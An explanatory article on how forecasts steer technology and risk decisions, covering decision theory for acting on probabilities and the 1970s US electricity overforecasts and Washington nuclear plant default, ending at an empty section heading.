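# Historical cases of forecasts steering technology and risk policy

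## What it means for a forecast to steer a decision

A forecast steers a decision when the people who control money, law or force act differently because of it. Public authorities and large companies often have to work from some picture of the future because they must commit long before they can see the result. A power station takes years to build, a vaccine takes months to make, and a law on family size shapes a population for decades. Forecasts have steered decisions in electricity planning, oil policy, birth control, epidemic response and climate policy, with results ranging from good to terrible. The theory comes from several fields. Meteorologists worked out when a warning is worth acting on, sociologists and economists studied what happens when people react to a prediction, and demographers have argued for decades about whether their tables of future population are predictions at all.

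### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A town has 300 children in its primary school, and the council wants to know how many places it will need in ten years. Enrolment has been growing by 4% a year, so an official compounds that rate and gets 444. This is a *projection*, a statement of what would happen if stated assumptions held, in this case that growth stays at 4%. The official could also describe a future in which a factory opens and young families arrive, and another in which the factory goes elsewhere and they leave. Each of these is a *scenario*, a coherent set of assumptions about the future that planners use to explore consequences, without implying how likely it is. A *forecast* is a statement of what will happen, ideally with a probability or range, such as "in ten years enrolment will be between 340 and 460, with 80% probability". Events can prove the forecast wrong but not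 the projection, which is wrong only if the official miscalculated.

The official reached 444 by *trend extrapolation*, which means forecasting by continuing a past growth rate or correlation. This works well over short periods in which nothing structural changes. But it discourages people from asking what drives the trend, according to *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a retrospective on US energy forecasts. A *mechanistic model* simulates the process that produces the outcome, such as infection passing between people in an epidemic or, for the school, births, house moves and each class's progress from year to year. Either method is worth the extra work only if it beats a *baseline forecast*, a deliberately simple one such as "no change", which for this school means 300 pupils.

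Now suppose the council votes to build for 444 pupils and borrows the money. Nobody has said that growth will stay at 4%, but the loan makes sense only if it stays near that, and the council has budgeted as though it will. Once a government bases its policy on a projection's assumptions, it is using the projection as a forecast, even if the author didn't call it one.

In *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, Keyfitz (1984) described how responsibility for population projections is divided. The statistical agency answers only for working out its assumptions correctly, and the user answers for treating the result as a forecast. Keyfitz also saw that this is convenient for the agency, which can publish a table with a medium line, knowing readers are likely to take that line as what will happen, and later deny having forecast it. Ahlburg and Lutz (1999), in *Introduction*,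 the opening chapter of a book on population forecasting, go further and call the distinction between projections and forecasts false in practice. They argue that demographers publish only a handful of the countless possible projections, and surely choose the central one because they think it is the most likely.

That argument is persuasive where there is a preferred middle line, but weaker where the assumptions are partly up to the reader. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's definition, reproduced in Loterre's *climate projection* entry, distinguishes projections from predictions because projections depend on a scenario of future emissions, whose assumptions may or may not come true. Future emissions depend partly on what governments do after reading the projections, so a modeller can honestly decline to say which scenario is most likely. But a government that then plans for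 only one scenario is still relying on it to come true.

### Accuracy and usefulness

A forecast that has steered a decision can be judged by whether it was accurate and whether it led to a better decision than people would have made without it. These criteria correspond to two of the three kinds of goodness that the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished in *What is a good forecast?* (1993). He used "quality" for the match between forecasts and observations, and "value" for the benefit that decision-makers get from using them. The third kind, "consistency", is the match between what forecasters believe and what they publish. A forecaster who privately thinks the chance of an event is 30% but announces 70% to get people to act fails on consistency, even if the warning does some good.

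A forecast's value does not depend only on its accuracy. Keyfitz mentions forecasts of falling school attendance and growing numbers of pensioners that were accurate but had no value because people disregarded them. Craig and colleagues note that a forecast of trouble can prompt people to avoid it, in which case the numerical miss is a sign of success. An accurate forecast can also do harm if officials respond to a real problem with a cruel or useless remedy.

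The question about the decision is much harder to answer because it requires a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if the people in charge had decided differently, and nobody observes that. The answer also depends on what they would have relied on instead of the forecast, since a mediocre forecast may be better than habit but worse than a rival forecast that was already available.

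### When a probability is high enough to act on

Meteorologists have a precise answer for simple cases. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it back to work by Ångström in 1922. Someone faces an event that would cause a loss L. Protection costs C, and whoever buys it pays C whether or not the event comes. The forecast probability of the event is p. Over many such occasions:

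- acting costs C every time;
- not acting costs L on a fraction p of the occasions and nothing on the rest, which averages pL.

Under the *cost-loss rule*, acting is worthwhile when p > C/L, where p is the probability of harm, C is the cost of acting, and L is the loss that acting would avoid. This is equivalent to C < pL, meaning that acting costs less than the expected loss it would avoid. If protection prevents only part of the damage, L is only that part, because the rest occurs either way.

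Suppose an extension to the school costs $2 million. If enrolment passes 400 and there is no extension, the council will spend $8 million on temporary classrooms, buses and a rushed building job. The council should therefore build if the probability of enrolment passing 400 is above 2/8, or 25%. If the forecast drops from 30% to 20%, the average cost of doing nothing drops from $2.4 million to $1.6 million, and the council should no longer build.

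In the 30% case, the council will most likely build an extension it turns out not to need, but building is still the right decision. Many real thresholds are far lower than the one in this case. Richardson lists cost-loss ratios of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard growers and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A grower with a ratio of 0.05 should protect the crop at a forecast probability of 6%, even though about 94 in 100 such alarms will be false. One false alarm is therefore poor evidence that a decision was bad.

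The same arithmetic can be used to value a forecasting method. Without a forecast, the user knows only how often the event happens and chooses the cheaper of always protecting or never protecting. If schools like this one outgrow their buildings one time in five, never extending is cheaper and costs $1.6 million on average. With perfect foresight, the council would build only when necessary, at an average cost of $0.4 million. A method that lowers the average to $1.0 million achieves half of the possible saving. That share varies sharply between users of the same forecast. Richardson found that yes-or-no rainfall forecasts for five days ahead gave users with a ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but gave no value to users with ratios above 0.6 or below 0.2. Probability forecasts were useful across a much wider range of ratios, because each user could act at a different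 threshold.

The rule requires reliable probabilities, meaning that events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time, and a decision-maker who cares only about the long-run average. It also requires costs and losses to be measured on one scale. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) counts human suffering as part of L, but then someone has to put a number on it. All of these conditions are hard to meet in public policy. Also, unlike in the fruit grower's case, the people who bear C are often not the people who would suffer L.

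The rule also treats the choice as now or never. Whether the council can wait depends on the *lead time*, the interval between committing to a measure and the measure taking effect. Suppose the council will know in a year whether enrolment will pass 400, and builders could still finish in time. Waiting would then cost $2 million only in the 30% of cases where the extension proves necessary, an average of $0.6 million. Building today costs $2 million whatever happens, so the council should wait, even though 30% is above the threshold.

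With a longer lead time, an extension begun next year opens late, and the council loses an amount D on buses and temporary rooms until it does. Waiting then costs p(C + D) on average, so building today is cheaper when p > C/(C + D). If D is $4 million, the threshold is 0.33 and the council still waits. If D is $5 million, it is 0.29 and the council builds. If D is $6 million, the late extension saves no more than it costs, so waiting gains nothing and the formula reduces to the simple rule, with a threshold of 0.25.

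The decision also depends on what can be undone. With D at $4 million, the council was going to wait, at an average cost of $1.8 million. If the council could instead spend the same $2 million on removable classrooms, it could resell them for $1 million if the children didn't come. Buying now would then cost $2 million less a 70% chance of getting $1 million back, or $1.3 million on average, which beats waiting even though the forecast is the same. Harm that can't be undone is also a reason to act early, because it makes delay more damaging, while a measure that can't be undone is a reason to wait.

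Decision-makers can sometimes commit in stages. The council might buy the land and the drawings now and hire builders only if the entering class passes 60 children. Passing 60 is a *trigger*, an observable event agreed in advance that starts or stops a measure. It has to come at least one lead time before the harm, or the building will be finished too late to prevent it.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

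So far p has been a fixed number that does not depend on who hears it. This assumption is reasonable for weather but often fails for people, and *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the sociologist Robert Merton, gives the standard explanation. In its parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a solvent bank is insolvent. Depositors queue for their money, the queues frighten more depositors, and the bank fails. Predicting the bank's collapse helped to cause it, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. For Merton the belief has to be false at the start, but a *self-fulfilling forecast* now commonly means one that prompts action which helps it come true, whether or not it had some truth in it to begin with. A *self-defeating forecast*, which Merton called the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote, prompts action that keeps it from coming true.

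The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public economic forecasts are impossible because publishing a forecast can change the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, replied that public forecasts can still be accurate. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) sets out their argument in its simplest form. A private prediction has no effect on events, but a public one may. The prediction ŷ and the outcome y are both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a function R gives the outcome that follows from each published prediction, so y = R(ŷ). A public prediction comes true if it equals the outcome that follows from it, ŷ = R(ŷ).

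If R, which gives the outcome for each published prediction ŷ, is continuous, some prediction must equal the outcome it produces. The outcome cannot be below a prediction of 0 or above a prediction of 1, so the curve y = R(ŷ) starts on or above the diagonal y = ŷ, ends on or below it, and must meet it somewhere. Suppose 90% of the school's places would fill if parents expected it to be empty, and each ten-point rise in the prediction lowers the share filled by five points. Then R(ŷ) = 0.9 − 0.5ŷ. If an official publishes a prediction of 90%, only 45% of places will fill, but a prediction of 60% will be correct.

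This proves less than it seems to, because the forecaster has to know R. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes knowing how far the public will believe the forecast. If parents react only half as strongly as the official assumed, a published forecast of 60% leads to an outcome of 75%. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that in an economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

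More than one prediction can also be correct. At Merton's bank, "no run" and "everyone runs" would each come true if depositors believed it, and accuracy gives a forecaster no reason to prefer the one in which the bank survives. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows more generally that an algorithm can always efficiently find predictions that shape outcomes and still match them on average, even where R is discontinuous. But those predictions can explain none of the variation in outcomes, even when other predictions would have steered people towards a more predictable result. Accuracy is therefore often attainable, contrary to Morgenstern, but it is weak evidence of whether the forecast did any good.

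This makes forecasts hard to score afterwards. Palacio-Vera notes that events may confirm a false self-altering prediction and refute a correct one. Suppose the council builds for 444 children, the new school draws families from the next town, and enrolment reaches 440. The forecast looks very accurate, but without the building there might have been 330 children. Or suppose an official warns of overcrowding, the council pays for places at other schools, and enrolment stays at 310. Either the warning worked or the school was never going to be overcrowded, and enrolment would be 310 in both cases.

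Forecasters have an interest in interpreting outcomes in their own favour. Merton remarked that the prophet will point to the course of events as proof of having been right all along, and a forecaster whose predicted disaster never happens can just as easily claim to have prevented it. To test that claim, an evaluator would want to see the original projection of what would happen without action, what happened in similar towns that did nothing, and whether enrolment turned before the measure could have taken effect.

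### Models that nobody can validate

How much trust a forecast deserves beforehand is a separate matter, and here a test by James Hodges and James Dewar is useful. They call a model validatable if it has the potential to yield predictions in which people can have high confidence. As Craig and colleagues report it, the situation being modelled must meet four conditions:

1. It must be observable.
2. Its structure must stay constant over time.
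3. It must stay constant across variations in conditions that the model does not specify.
4. It must allow people to collect ample and accurate data.

Satellite orbits meet these conditions, which is why satellite navigation works. Craig and colleagues judge that long-range energy forecasts fail the second and third. Over two or more decades, people invent technologies and change their habits, and some event outside the model, such as a war or a new law, alters the relationships inside it. The same reasoning applies to long-range forecasts of births, or of how people behave in a long epidemic. Having plenty of data does not solve the problem, because the structure the data describe may not last. The problem is worse when people react to a forecast, because publishing it changes the conditions, and few models include that change.

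A model that fails the test can still be useful. Hodges (1991) argues in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* that models nobody can adequately validate, including most combat analysis models, still have legitimate uses. Craig and colleagues' list of uses for energy models omits accurate prediction of the future but includes exposing gaps in the data, finding the physical limits on what could happen, and thinking through the consequences of a choice.

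The errors of such a model are both large and unknown, so it can't give a decision-maker a reliable value of p for the cost-loss rule. No long-range model of the town can establish that the chance of passing 400 pupils is 30% rather than 20%, and the council's threshold of 25% lies between the two. If every defensible estimate were above the threshold, the council could build despite the imprecision. When the estimates fall on both sides, more decimal places from the same model won't help, and the council does better to look for a cheaper or more reversible way to add classrooms.

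## US electricity demand forecasts and the power plants ordered in the 1970s

Until the early 1970s, American electric utilities forecast demand mostly by extrapolating past trends, and the method served them well. Demand rose almost every year and doubled about every ten years, a growth rate of roughly 7% a year. *Electricity Planning* (1980), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, found the method appropriate for its time. Energy was cheap, the economy grew steadily, and ever larger power stations kept lowering the price of electricity. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reported that most utilities' forecasts left out price and national income. The omission did little harm while both changed smoothly.

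Growth in US electricity load slowed from 7.1% a year between 1960 and 1972 to 2.6% a year between 1973 and 1982.

The gap between 7% and 2.5% annual growth matters because growth compounds. If a utility's demand starts at 10,000 megawatts (MW), ten years of 7% growth raises it to 10,000 × 1.07¹⁰, or about 19,700 MW. Growth of 2.5% raises it to 10,000 × 1.025¹⁰, or about 12,800 MW. A utility that plans for 7% but sees 2.5% therefore builds 9,700 MW of new plant, equivalent to nearly ten large reactors of about 1,000 MW each, to meet 2,800 MW of new demand.

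A utility that has overestimated demand growth can't avoid a surplus just by ordering no more plants, because plants take so long to build. GAO put the time to complete a coal or nuclear plant at 8 to 14 years. Suppose it takes eight, and the utility stops ordering the day demand growth slows to 2.5% a year. The plants already ordered will still bring capacity to 17,200 MW in the eighth year, when demand is 12,200 MW. Demand will then need almost another 14 years to catch up. The utility can avoid this surplus only by abandoning partly built plants.

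### The NERC fan

From 1974, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, published a yearly summary of utilities' ten-year forecasts. When the forecasts are plotted on a single chart, each year's line climbs less steeply than the one before, so the lines fan out. The growth rates below come from *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a brief by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). The last column shows the total growth when each rate is compounded.

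| Forecast made in | Growth forecast for the next ten years (% a year) | Demand after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7 | 174 |
| 1978 | 5.2 | 166 |
| 1979 | 4.7 | 158 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 148 |
| 1981 | 3.4 | 140 |
| 1982 | 3.0 | 134 |
| 1983 | 2.8 | 132 |
| 1984 | 2.5 | 128 |

US electricity demand grew about 3% a year in the 1980s. Forecasts from the late 1970s were nearly double that rate, and those from the early 1980s were close to it.

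Nelson and Peck (1985) reviewed this record in *The NERC Fan*, and Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989) asked in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* whether forecasters should have done better. They compared the projections, which had proved too high, with benchmark forecasts from simple, well-established types of models, a fairer standard than hindsight. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, a technical analysis of the forecasts from 1974 to 1983, tentatively attributes the errors to an unexpected economic slowdown and a misjudgment about electricity prices. Forecasters either did not expect higher prices to last or underestimated how strongly customers would respond to them. Not expecting higher prices to last was at least partly bad luck, but underestimating customers' response was a fault in the forecasting.

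If each forecast had made full use of the available evidence, the next revision should have been about as likely to go up as down. The Office of Technology Assessment records that the utilities' estimates instead fell every year from 1974 to 1983. If increases and cuts were equally likely, the chance of nine cuts in a row would be 1 in 512. This overstates the case against the forecasters, because a second oil shock in 1979 and the recessions that followed account for some of the later cuts. Still, utilities appear to have spent most of a decade treating slow growth as a temporary departure from 7%. By 1983 they were forecasting 2.8%, while a forecast that simply continued the average since 1973 would have given 2.6%.

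In 1980 utilities told the Department of Energy that peak demand would grow by 4.3% a year through 1989. GAO reports that the department itself projected 2.06% through 1983, to reflect the continuing slowdown. Summer peak demand grew by 2.9% a year from 1979 to 1983, according to industry figures in *Measures of Economic Growth and of Electricity Demand*, while electricity use grew by 1.0%. Utilities have to build for the peak but earn their revenue on the electricity they sell, so the slower growth in use made the new plants even harder to pay for.

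### Forecasts for the year 2000

Longer-term forecasts of total US energy use were also too high. Craig and colleagues compared forecasts from the 1970s with actual use in 2000, which was at the very bottom of the forecast range. In the last official forecast before the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Dupree and West projected that the country would use 201 exajoules (EJ) in 2000, with growth of 3.6% a year. It used 103 EJ. Dupree cut the forecast to 172 EJ in 1975 to allow for higher prices and new policies, but the new figure was still more than 65% too high.

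The energy analyst Chauncey Starr relied on two correlations. Energy use had risen in step with national output for decades, and Starr assumed that both this relationship and the growth of output would continue, but neither did. Starr also projected that the share of primary energy used to generate electricity would keep growing by 2.6% a year and reach about 50% by 2000, but it reached 33%. At the projected rate, the share would have hit 100% another 27 years later, and Starr did not consider what the upper limit on that share might be.

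Econometric models, which estimate from past data how demand responds to variables such as price and income, didn't solve the problem. Huss examined utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982 and found that econometric methods did no better than trend extrapolation and judgement in any sector. A 1979 econometric forecast co-written by the economist Dale Jorgenson had energy prices for 2000 about right but overestimated consumption, at 168 EJ. Later analysts could get the correct consumption from such models only by entering prices several times higher than the real ones. They thought this was because the models could not represent technology changing in response to economic conditions. People had found ways to use less energy that were missing from the historical data.

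A much older study, *Resources in America's Future*, published in 1963, came closer, projecting 141 EJ for 2000. Its projection for 1980 was almost exactly right, but only because two errors cancelled out. It had been too low for the 1960s and missed the slowdown of the 1970s. Accurate totals often conceal offsetting errors. *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts* found that federal five-year forecasts made between 1982 and 1998 missed total consumption by an average of only 0.1%, while overestimating industry's use by 5.9% and underestimating transport's by 4.5%.

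### The lower forecasts

In 1976 the physicist Amory Lovins published a "soft energy path", a scenario in which the United States used energy far more efficiently and moved to renewable sources. He argued that this future was feasible and desirable, not that it was the most likely. The scenario's total for energy use in 2000 was almost exactly right, which hardly any forecast of the period managed, but much of the detail was wrong. Energy use was falling by 2000 in the scenario, whereas it actually rose by 1.7% a year through the 1990s. The scenario included no nuclear power, which actually supplied 22%. Renewables supplied 7%, far less than the scenario called for.

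So the scenario deserves less credit as a prediction than its total suggests. Lovins was right about how much energy could be saved, an estimate based on many engineering and cost calculations about buildings and machines. The trend forecasters could not use such information in their method.

Experts at the time judged Lovins's scenario according to their prior views. Craig and colleagues reproduce a survey in which Greenberger and others asked nearly 200 energy specialists to grade the major studies from A to E. Those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins an E for quality, and those who favoured conservation gave him an A−. A utility executive would have learned little by asking experts whether to take his low number seriously.

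California's Energy Commission produced a more practical low forecast using *end-use analysis*. It counted the equipment that consumes electricity, estimated how much each kind uses, and added up the results. Suppose the share of homes in a valley with air conditioners rises from 20% to 95% in ten years, or about 17% a year. Another ten years at that rate would put air conditioners in 451% of homes, so an analyst who is counting homes can see that growth has to slow. By the late 1970s nearly every household in the Sacramento Valley had air conditioning, and this was central to the commission's correct conclusion that growth in electricity demand would slow. The argument could have failed if people had started cooling their homes more or building much larger ones, but the total electricity used for home air conditioning changed little between 1975 and 1999.

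A 1974 law required the commission to make an independent forecast of electricity demand, which it did by combining end-use analysis with econometrics. For four of the five major utilities, it adopted its own staff's numbers because the companies had allowed too little for conservation and rising electricity prices. It then ordered the companies to revise their plans. According to GAO, they cut their 20-year supply plans by 8,000 MW, or about eight large power plants.

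The forecast was partly self-fulfilling because California, and later the federal government, wrote the results of the technical analysis into law, which lowered demand further. This makes the commission's accuracy less impressive as prediction but the decision no worse, because the savings were real and Californians did not need the plants.

### Cancelled reactors and spare capacity

Elsewhere utilities mostly learned of the drop in electricity demand after they had ordered their plants. The Atomic Energy Commission called the drop "entirely unexpected" in its last annual report on the nuclear industry (quoted in Davis, 2019, *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*). By the end of September 1974 utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, and they never completed any ordered after 1973. The commission had helped to create the expectation that demand would keep growing. Craig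 and colleagues describe its 1962 forecast as designed to sell nuclear plants.

From 1972 to 1983, utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear units, over twice as many as the coal units they cancelled. They had already spent at least $50 million at each of 26 cancelled sites, for a total of almost $10 billion in 1982 dollars. But they finished many other plants, and the *reserve margin*, the percentage by which available capacity exceeds peak demand, rose from about 21% in 1973 to a high of about 37%.

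The demand forecasts were not the only cause. Inflation made borrowing expensive, and nuclear plants due in the 1980s cost more than five times as much in constant dollars as those completed in 1971. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), another GAO report, lists financing, slow regulation, doubts about nuclear power and construction problems alongside the fall in demand growth. Some of these reactors would have been in trouble even if demand had kept rising by 7% a year, but utilities would have found it much harder to cancel plants that customers needed.

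State regulators could disallow the costs of a cancelled plant, which meant that the utility could not recover them through customers' bills and its shareholders bore them. *Nuclear plant cancellations*, an article in the journal *Energy*, found that ratepayers and taxpayers had instead borne the great majority of cancellation costs, although they had little or no control over the planning.

The same regulators were supposed to check the forecasts. When GAO surveyed the states in 1979, only 19 of the 41 that answered had made their own forecasts or analyses to test the utilities' numbers. Most of the 19 got significantly lower figures than the utilities did, and only two got similar figures. Only six states had given utilities minimum criteria for forecasting. Louisiana's utilities generally submitted their forecasts after they had committed to building the plants, and in Washington, where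 public utilities were then building five reactors, they did not have to justify the need for a new plant to any state agency. GAO estimated that one percentage point of annual growth in demand through 1989 meant more than $108 billion in construction.

When regulators scrutinized a proposed plant, they could change the outcome. In 1979, after extensive hearings, Wisconsin's Public Service Commission rejected a $1.4 billion reactor, mainly because the utilities could not show that they needed a plant that large.

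### Whether the utilities could have known

The usual defence of the utilities, that nobody could have foreseen the oil shocks, is largely fair for orders placed before the embargo. The Office of Technology Assessment found it "no surprise" that utilities planning in the late 1960s and early 1970s built too much, and demand then changed abruptly. A federal *Staff analysis of electric utility energy savings, December 1973 through June 1974* found generation 7% below forecast on average and attributed more than half of the gap to conservation.

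The defence is much weaker after 1974, when everyone had seen demand stall and prices jump. It also doesn't excuse planning on a single growth rate. A utility could recognise that annual growth over ten years might be 4% instead of 7% without predicting an embargo. As late as 1979, utilities in only 10 of 42 states were giving regulators a range of growth rates. But forecasts that give a range can still be overconfident. In 1992 NERC gave an 80% probability that peak demand would grow by between 0.7% and 2.9% a year. Hudson (1993), in *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, doubted that anyone could be so sure, given that NERC had projected 4.0% about a decade earlier.

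Utilities also had a legitimate reason to favor high forecasts, because they had a duty to supply power reliably and many people thought a shortage would cost far more than a surplus. The EPRI Journal (1978), published by the industry's research institute, repeated a federal warning that shortages were possible by 1979 and would "almost certainly" come by the mid-1980s.

The cost-loss rule determines how much extra capacity is justified. If lacking one plant's output would cost customers four times as much as the plant, the utility should build any plant with more than a 25% chance of being needed. That means planning for a level of demand that has a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, which is above the central forecast. To know how far above, the utility needs a probability distribution rather than a single trend line. The justified margin also shrinks as plants become more expensive.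 Reactor costs far more than doubled, and a doubling alone would raise the threshold to 50% and remove the case for extra capacity if the cost of a shortage stayed the same.

The predicted shortages did not occur, even though the country had about 75,000 MW less capacity in the summer of 1982 than utilities had forecast in 1977. The reserve margin that summer was still about 33%. Yet the Department of Energy went on to argue that the industry needed to build a substantial amount of new capacity in large plants. GAO's *The Department of Energy's Electricity Policy Project* (1984) found that the department had assumed growth of 3% a year, although its own model's most likely figure was 2.49%. The higher rate added more than 80,000 MW to the estimate.

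By then, utilities had become wary of surplus capacity. They kept cutting their forecasts until 1987, and demand then slightly exceeded the forecasts for several years. Hudson noted that many utilities now had an incentive to keep their forecasts low, because a high forecast would bring pressure to commit to large plants they might not need.

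## The Washington nuclear plants and who paid for a wrong forecast

In the 1970s public utilities in Washington State began building five nuclear reactors because forecasters expected an electricity shortage by the mid-1980s, but they finished only one. In 1983 their joint agency, the Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS), defaulted on the bonds for two of the others, then the largest municipal bond default in American history. Utilities across the country were overestimating demand at the time, but the Washington case also shows how a forecast carried over into contracts that determined who would pay if it was wrong.

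### From forecast to contract

Most of the Northwest's electricity came from dams on the Columbia River, and a federal agency, the Bonneville Power Administration, sold about half of the region's supply. By the mid-1960s utilities had used most of the good dam sites. In 1968 Bonneville and its customers announced the Hydro-Thermal Power Program, a plan for 20 nuclear plants, two coal plants and more hydropower by 1990, at an estimated cost of $15 billion. Forecasters at the time expected demand to grow by about 6% a year.

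Planners had little fear of building too much. The Northwest Power Planning Council's *1983 Northwest Conservation and Electric Power Plan* (1983) explains that in the 1950s and 1960s, growing demand had always absorbed any surplus, and each new dam had lowered the price of power. A decade later, demand did not absorb the surplus from new nuclear plants, and the plants did not lower the price of power.

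Bonneville could not legally build power plants, so it devised *net billing*. A utility bought a share in a WPPSS reactor, and Bonneville covered the cost by taking it off the utility's power bill. In an example from a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council (the planning council's current name), a utility owes WPPSS $15,000 a month for its share and owes Bonneville $20,000 for power. It pays WPPSS the $15,000 and Bonneville only $5,000. The utility pays nothing extra directly for its share, but Bonneville has to raise everyone's rates to recover the $15,000. The payments continue even if WPPSS never finishes the reactor.

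Plants 1, 2 and 3 were net-billed. A 1972 tax ruling prevented the same arrangement for later plants, so the utilities that wanted plants 4 and 5 had to bear the risk themselves. They signed *take-or-pay* contracts, which obliged them to pay whether or not the plants were completed or anyone needed the power.

The regional forecast behind the plants came from the Pacific Northwest Utilities Conference Committee (PNUCC), which added up its members' figures and reported the total to Bonneville. Some members used consultants or their own staff, and some simply guessed. Many small utilities had no forecasters, so Bonneville prepared their figures, which they then passed to PNUCC. The total therefore partly repeated Bonneville's own forecasts, though it looked like confirmation from around a hundred utilities.

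PNUCC's members mostly extended the growth of the previous two or three years, and they assumed that customers would not use less power when prices rose. *The Path Along the Ridge* (Lee 1983) notes that their forecasts had consistently exceeded actual demand since 1969–70. The gap widened after 1973, and in the late 1970s it was regularly more than ten percentage points. One likely reason is that private utilities lost their supply of cheap federal hydropower in 1973. Their rates rose and their customers used less power, which the forecasters may have missed.

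On 24 June 1976 Bonneville's administrator, Don Hodel, issued a "notice of insufficiency", warning utilities that without new power sources Bonneville could not meet the growth in their needs by the mid-1980s. For the many utilities that bought all their electricity from Bonneville, plants 4 and 5 were the obvious alternative. In July, 88 utilities signed on to the two plants. A month later WPPSS raised its cost estimate for them by $540 million, or 23%.

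### The rival forecasts of 1976

Seattle had the option of taking a 10% share of plants 4 and 5. An environmental group sued the city over the plan, then dropped the case in return for an independent study of future demand. *Energy 1990*, published in January 1976, predicted that people would use less electricity as the price rose and estimated how much electricity the city could save through conservation. At the time, PNUCC was predicting that demand would grow by nearly 5% a year.

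Bonneville's residential rate in 1974 was about a third of a cent per kilowatt-hour, so one extra cent would have quadrupled it. The utilities nevertheless thought that an increase of a few cents would go unnoticed. In July, after contentious hearings, the city council voted to stay out.

Bonneville had meanwhile paid an engineering firm, Skidmore, Owings & Merrill, to study conservation. Just before the deadline for signing, the firm reported that the region could save electricity for as little as one-sixth the cost of generating it in a new reactor. Bonneville let the utilities sign and withheld the report until October, although reporters had learned its conclusions soon after the firm completed it. Bonneville then called the study "full of holes" and argued that the region would need the reactors even with an aggressive conservation program.

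The Skidmore study was about cost, so it could not show that PNUCC's forecast was wrong. But even a utility that believed the forecast would have wanted to know about a cheaper way to meet part of the predicted demand, and Bonneville withheld this information from its customers when they most needed it.

The Northwest Energy Policy Project, which worked for the region's governors, soon produced a lower forecast. GAO's *Region at the Crossroads* (1978) compared the project's growth rate of 2.7% a year with the utilities' 4.8%. If the lower rate proved more realistic and the region moderately encouraged conservation, the coal and nuclear plants already approved would be enough until 1995.

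Over ten years, the difference between 4.8% and 2.7% annual growth in electricity use equals the output of about eight 1,000 MW reactors. The region used 16,600 average megawatts in 1980, where one average megawatt is one megawatt supplied continuously all year. By 1990, use would reach about 26,500 at the higher rate and about 21,700 at the lower. Lee's rule of thumb is that a 1,000 MW reactor delivers 600 average megawatts.

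A utility manager in 1976 could not have known which forecast would prove right, and *Energy 1990* had no track record. But the disagreement was public and involved billions of dollars, which was a good reason to take a smaller share or to wait. By 1983 PNUCC's own forecast had fallen to 2.0%.

### The forecast's share of the failure

Utilities could still have stopped construction fairly cheaply in 1980, when plant 4 was 13% complete and plant 5 was 8% complete. GAO's *Transfer of Construction Funds from Nuclear Powerplants to Electricity Conservation* (1980) estimated that stopping that March would leave $1.6 billion in sunk and termination costs and free $4.0 billion. It estimated that about $3.5 billion of the freed money would pay for enough conservation and renewable energy to match the two plants' average output by 1990. GAO cautioned that the savings would depend on decisions by thousands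 of households and firms, which nobody could direct the way WPPSS directed construction.

WPPSS kept building plants 4 and 5 until May 1981 and abandoned them in January 1982. By then its cost estimate for all five plants had risen from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the authority to sign the contracts for plants 4 and 5 and did not have to repay the debt. WPPSS defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds that August.

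| Plant | Early estimate ($ billion) | Final cost or last estimate ($ billion) | Outcome | Who mostly paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.3 | Halted in 1982, 65% complete | Bonneville's customers |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.2 | Completed in 1984 | Bonneville's customers |
| 3 | 1.4 | 4.6 | Halted in 1983, 76% complete | Bonneville's customers |
| 4 | 1.4 | 3.6 | Abandoned in 1982 | Bondholders |
| 5 | 1.3 | 6.2 | Abandoned in 1982 | Bondholders |

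The courts upheld net billing, so Bonneville's customers had to pay for plants 1 and 3, which never produced any power. Four increases between 1979 and 1983 raised Bonneville's rates more than sixfold. In 2020 Bonneville was still paying $87 million a year for the two unfinished plants.

Most of the utilities wanted plants 4 and 5 because of the forecast, although some also wanted to own large plants and depend less on Bonneville. The forecast does not explain the cost overruns, since even plant 2, which has supplied the region since 1984, cost about seven times its original estimate. Engineers were still designing the plants while crews built them, so the crews repeatedly had to stop and redo finished work.

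WPPSS also borrowed money to pay interest during construction instead of charging the utilities' customers for it. Interest rates then reached record levels. By March 1981, 45 cents of every dollar it borrowed for plants 4 and 5 went to interest. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council considers financing the biggest of WPPSS's problems.

In 1975 a federal judge ordered Bonneville to carry out an environmental review, which took until 1980. The utilities went ahead with plants 4 and 5 without waiting for Bonneville to guarantee the debt. The loss already existed when the 1983 court ruling moved it from the utilities to the bondholders, because WPPSS had abandoned the plants 17 months earlier.

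If demand had grown as PNUCC expected, the utilities would have needed the plants and might have finished them, but at several times the promised cost. The utilities would probably not have started plants 4 and 5 if they had believed a lower forecast, and there would have been no default.

These causes also reinforced one another. According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Introduction to the Fifth Power Plan*, the five plants were the main reason the region's retail rates rose by 66% in real terms in the early 1980s, which made demand plummet. The forecast was therefore partly self-defeating, because the utilities built plants to meet high demand, then reduced that demand by charging customers for the construction. PNUCC's assumption that price did not affect demand was probably its most expensive mistake.

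### Planning with a range

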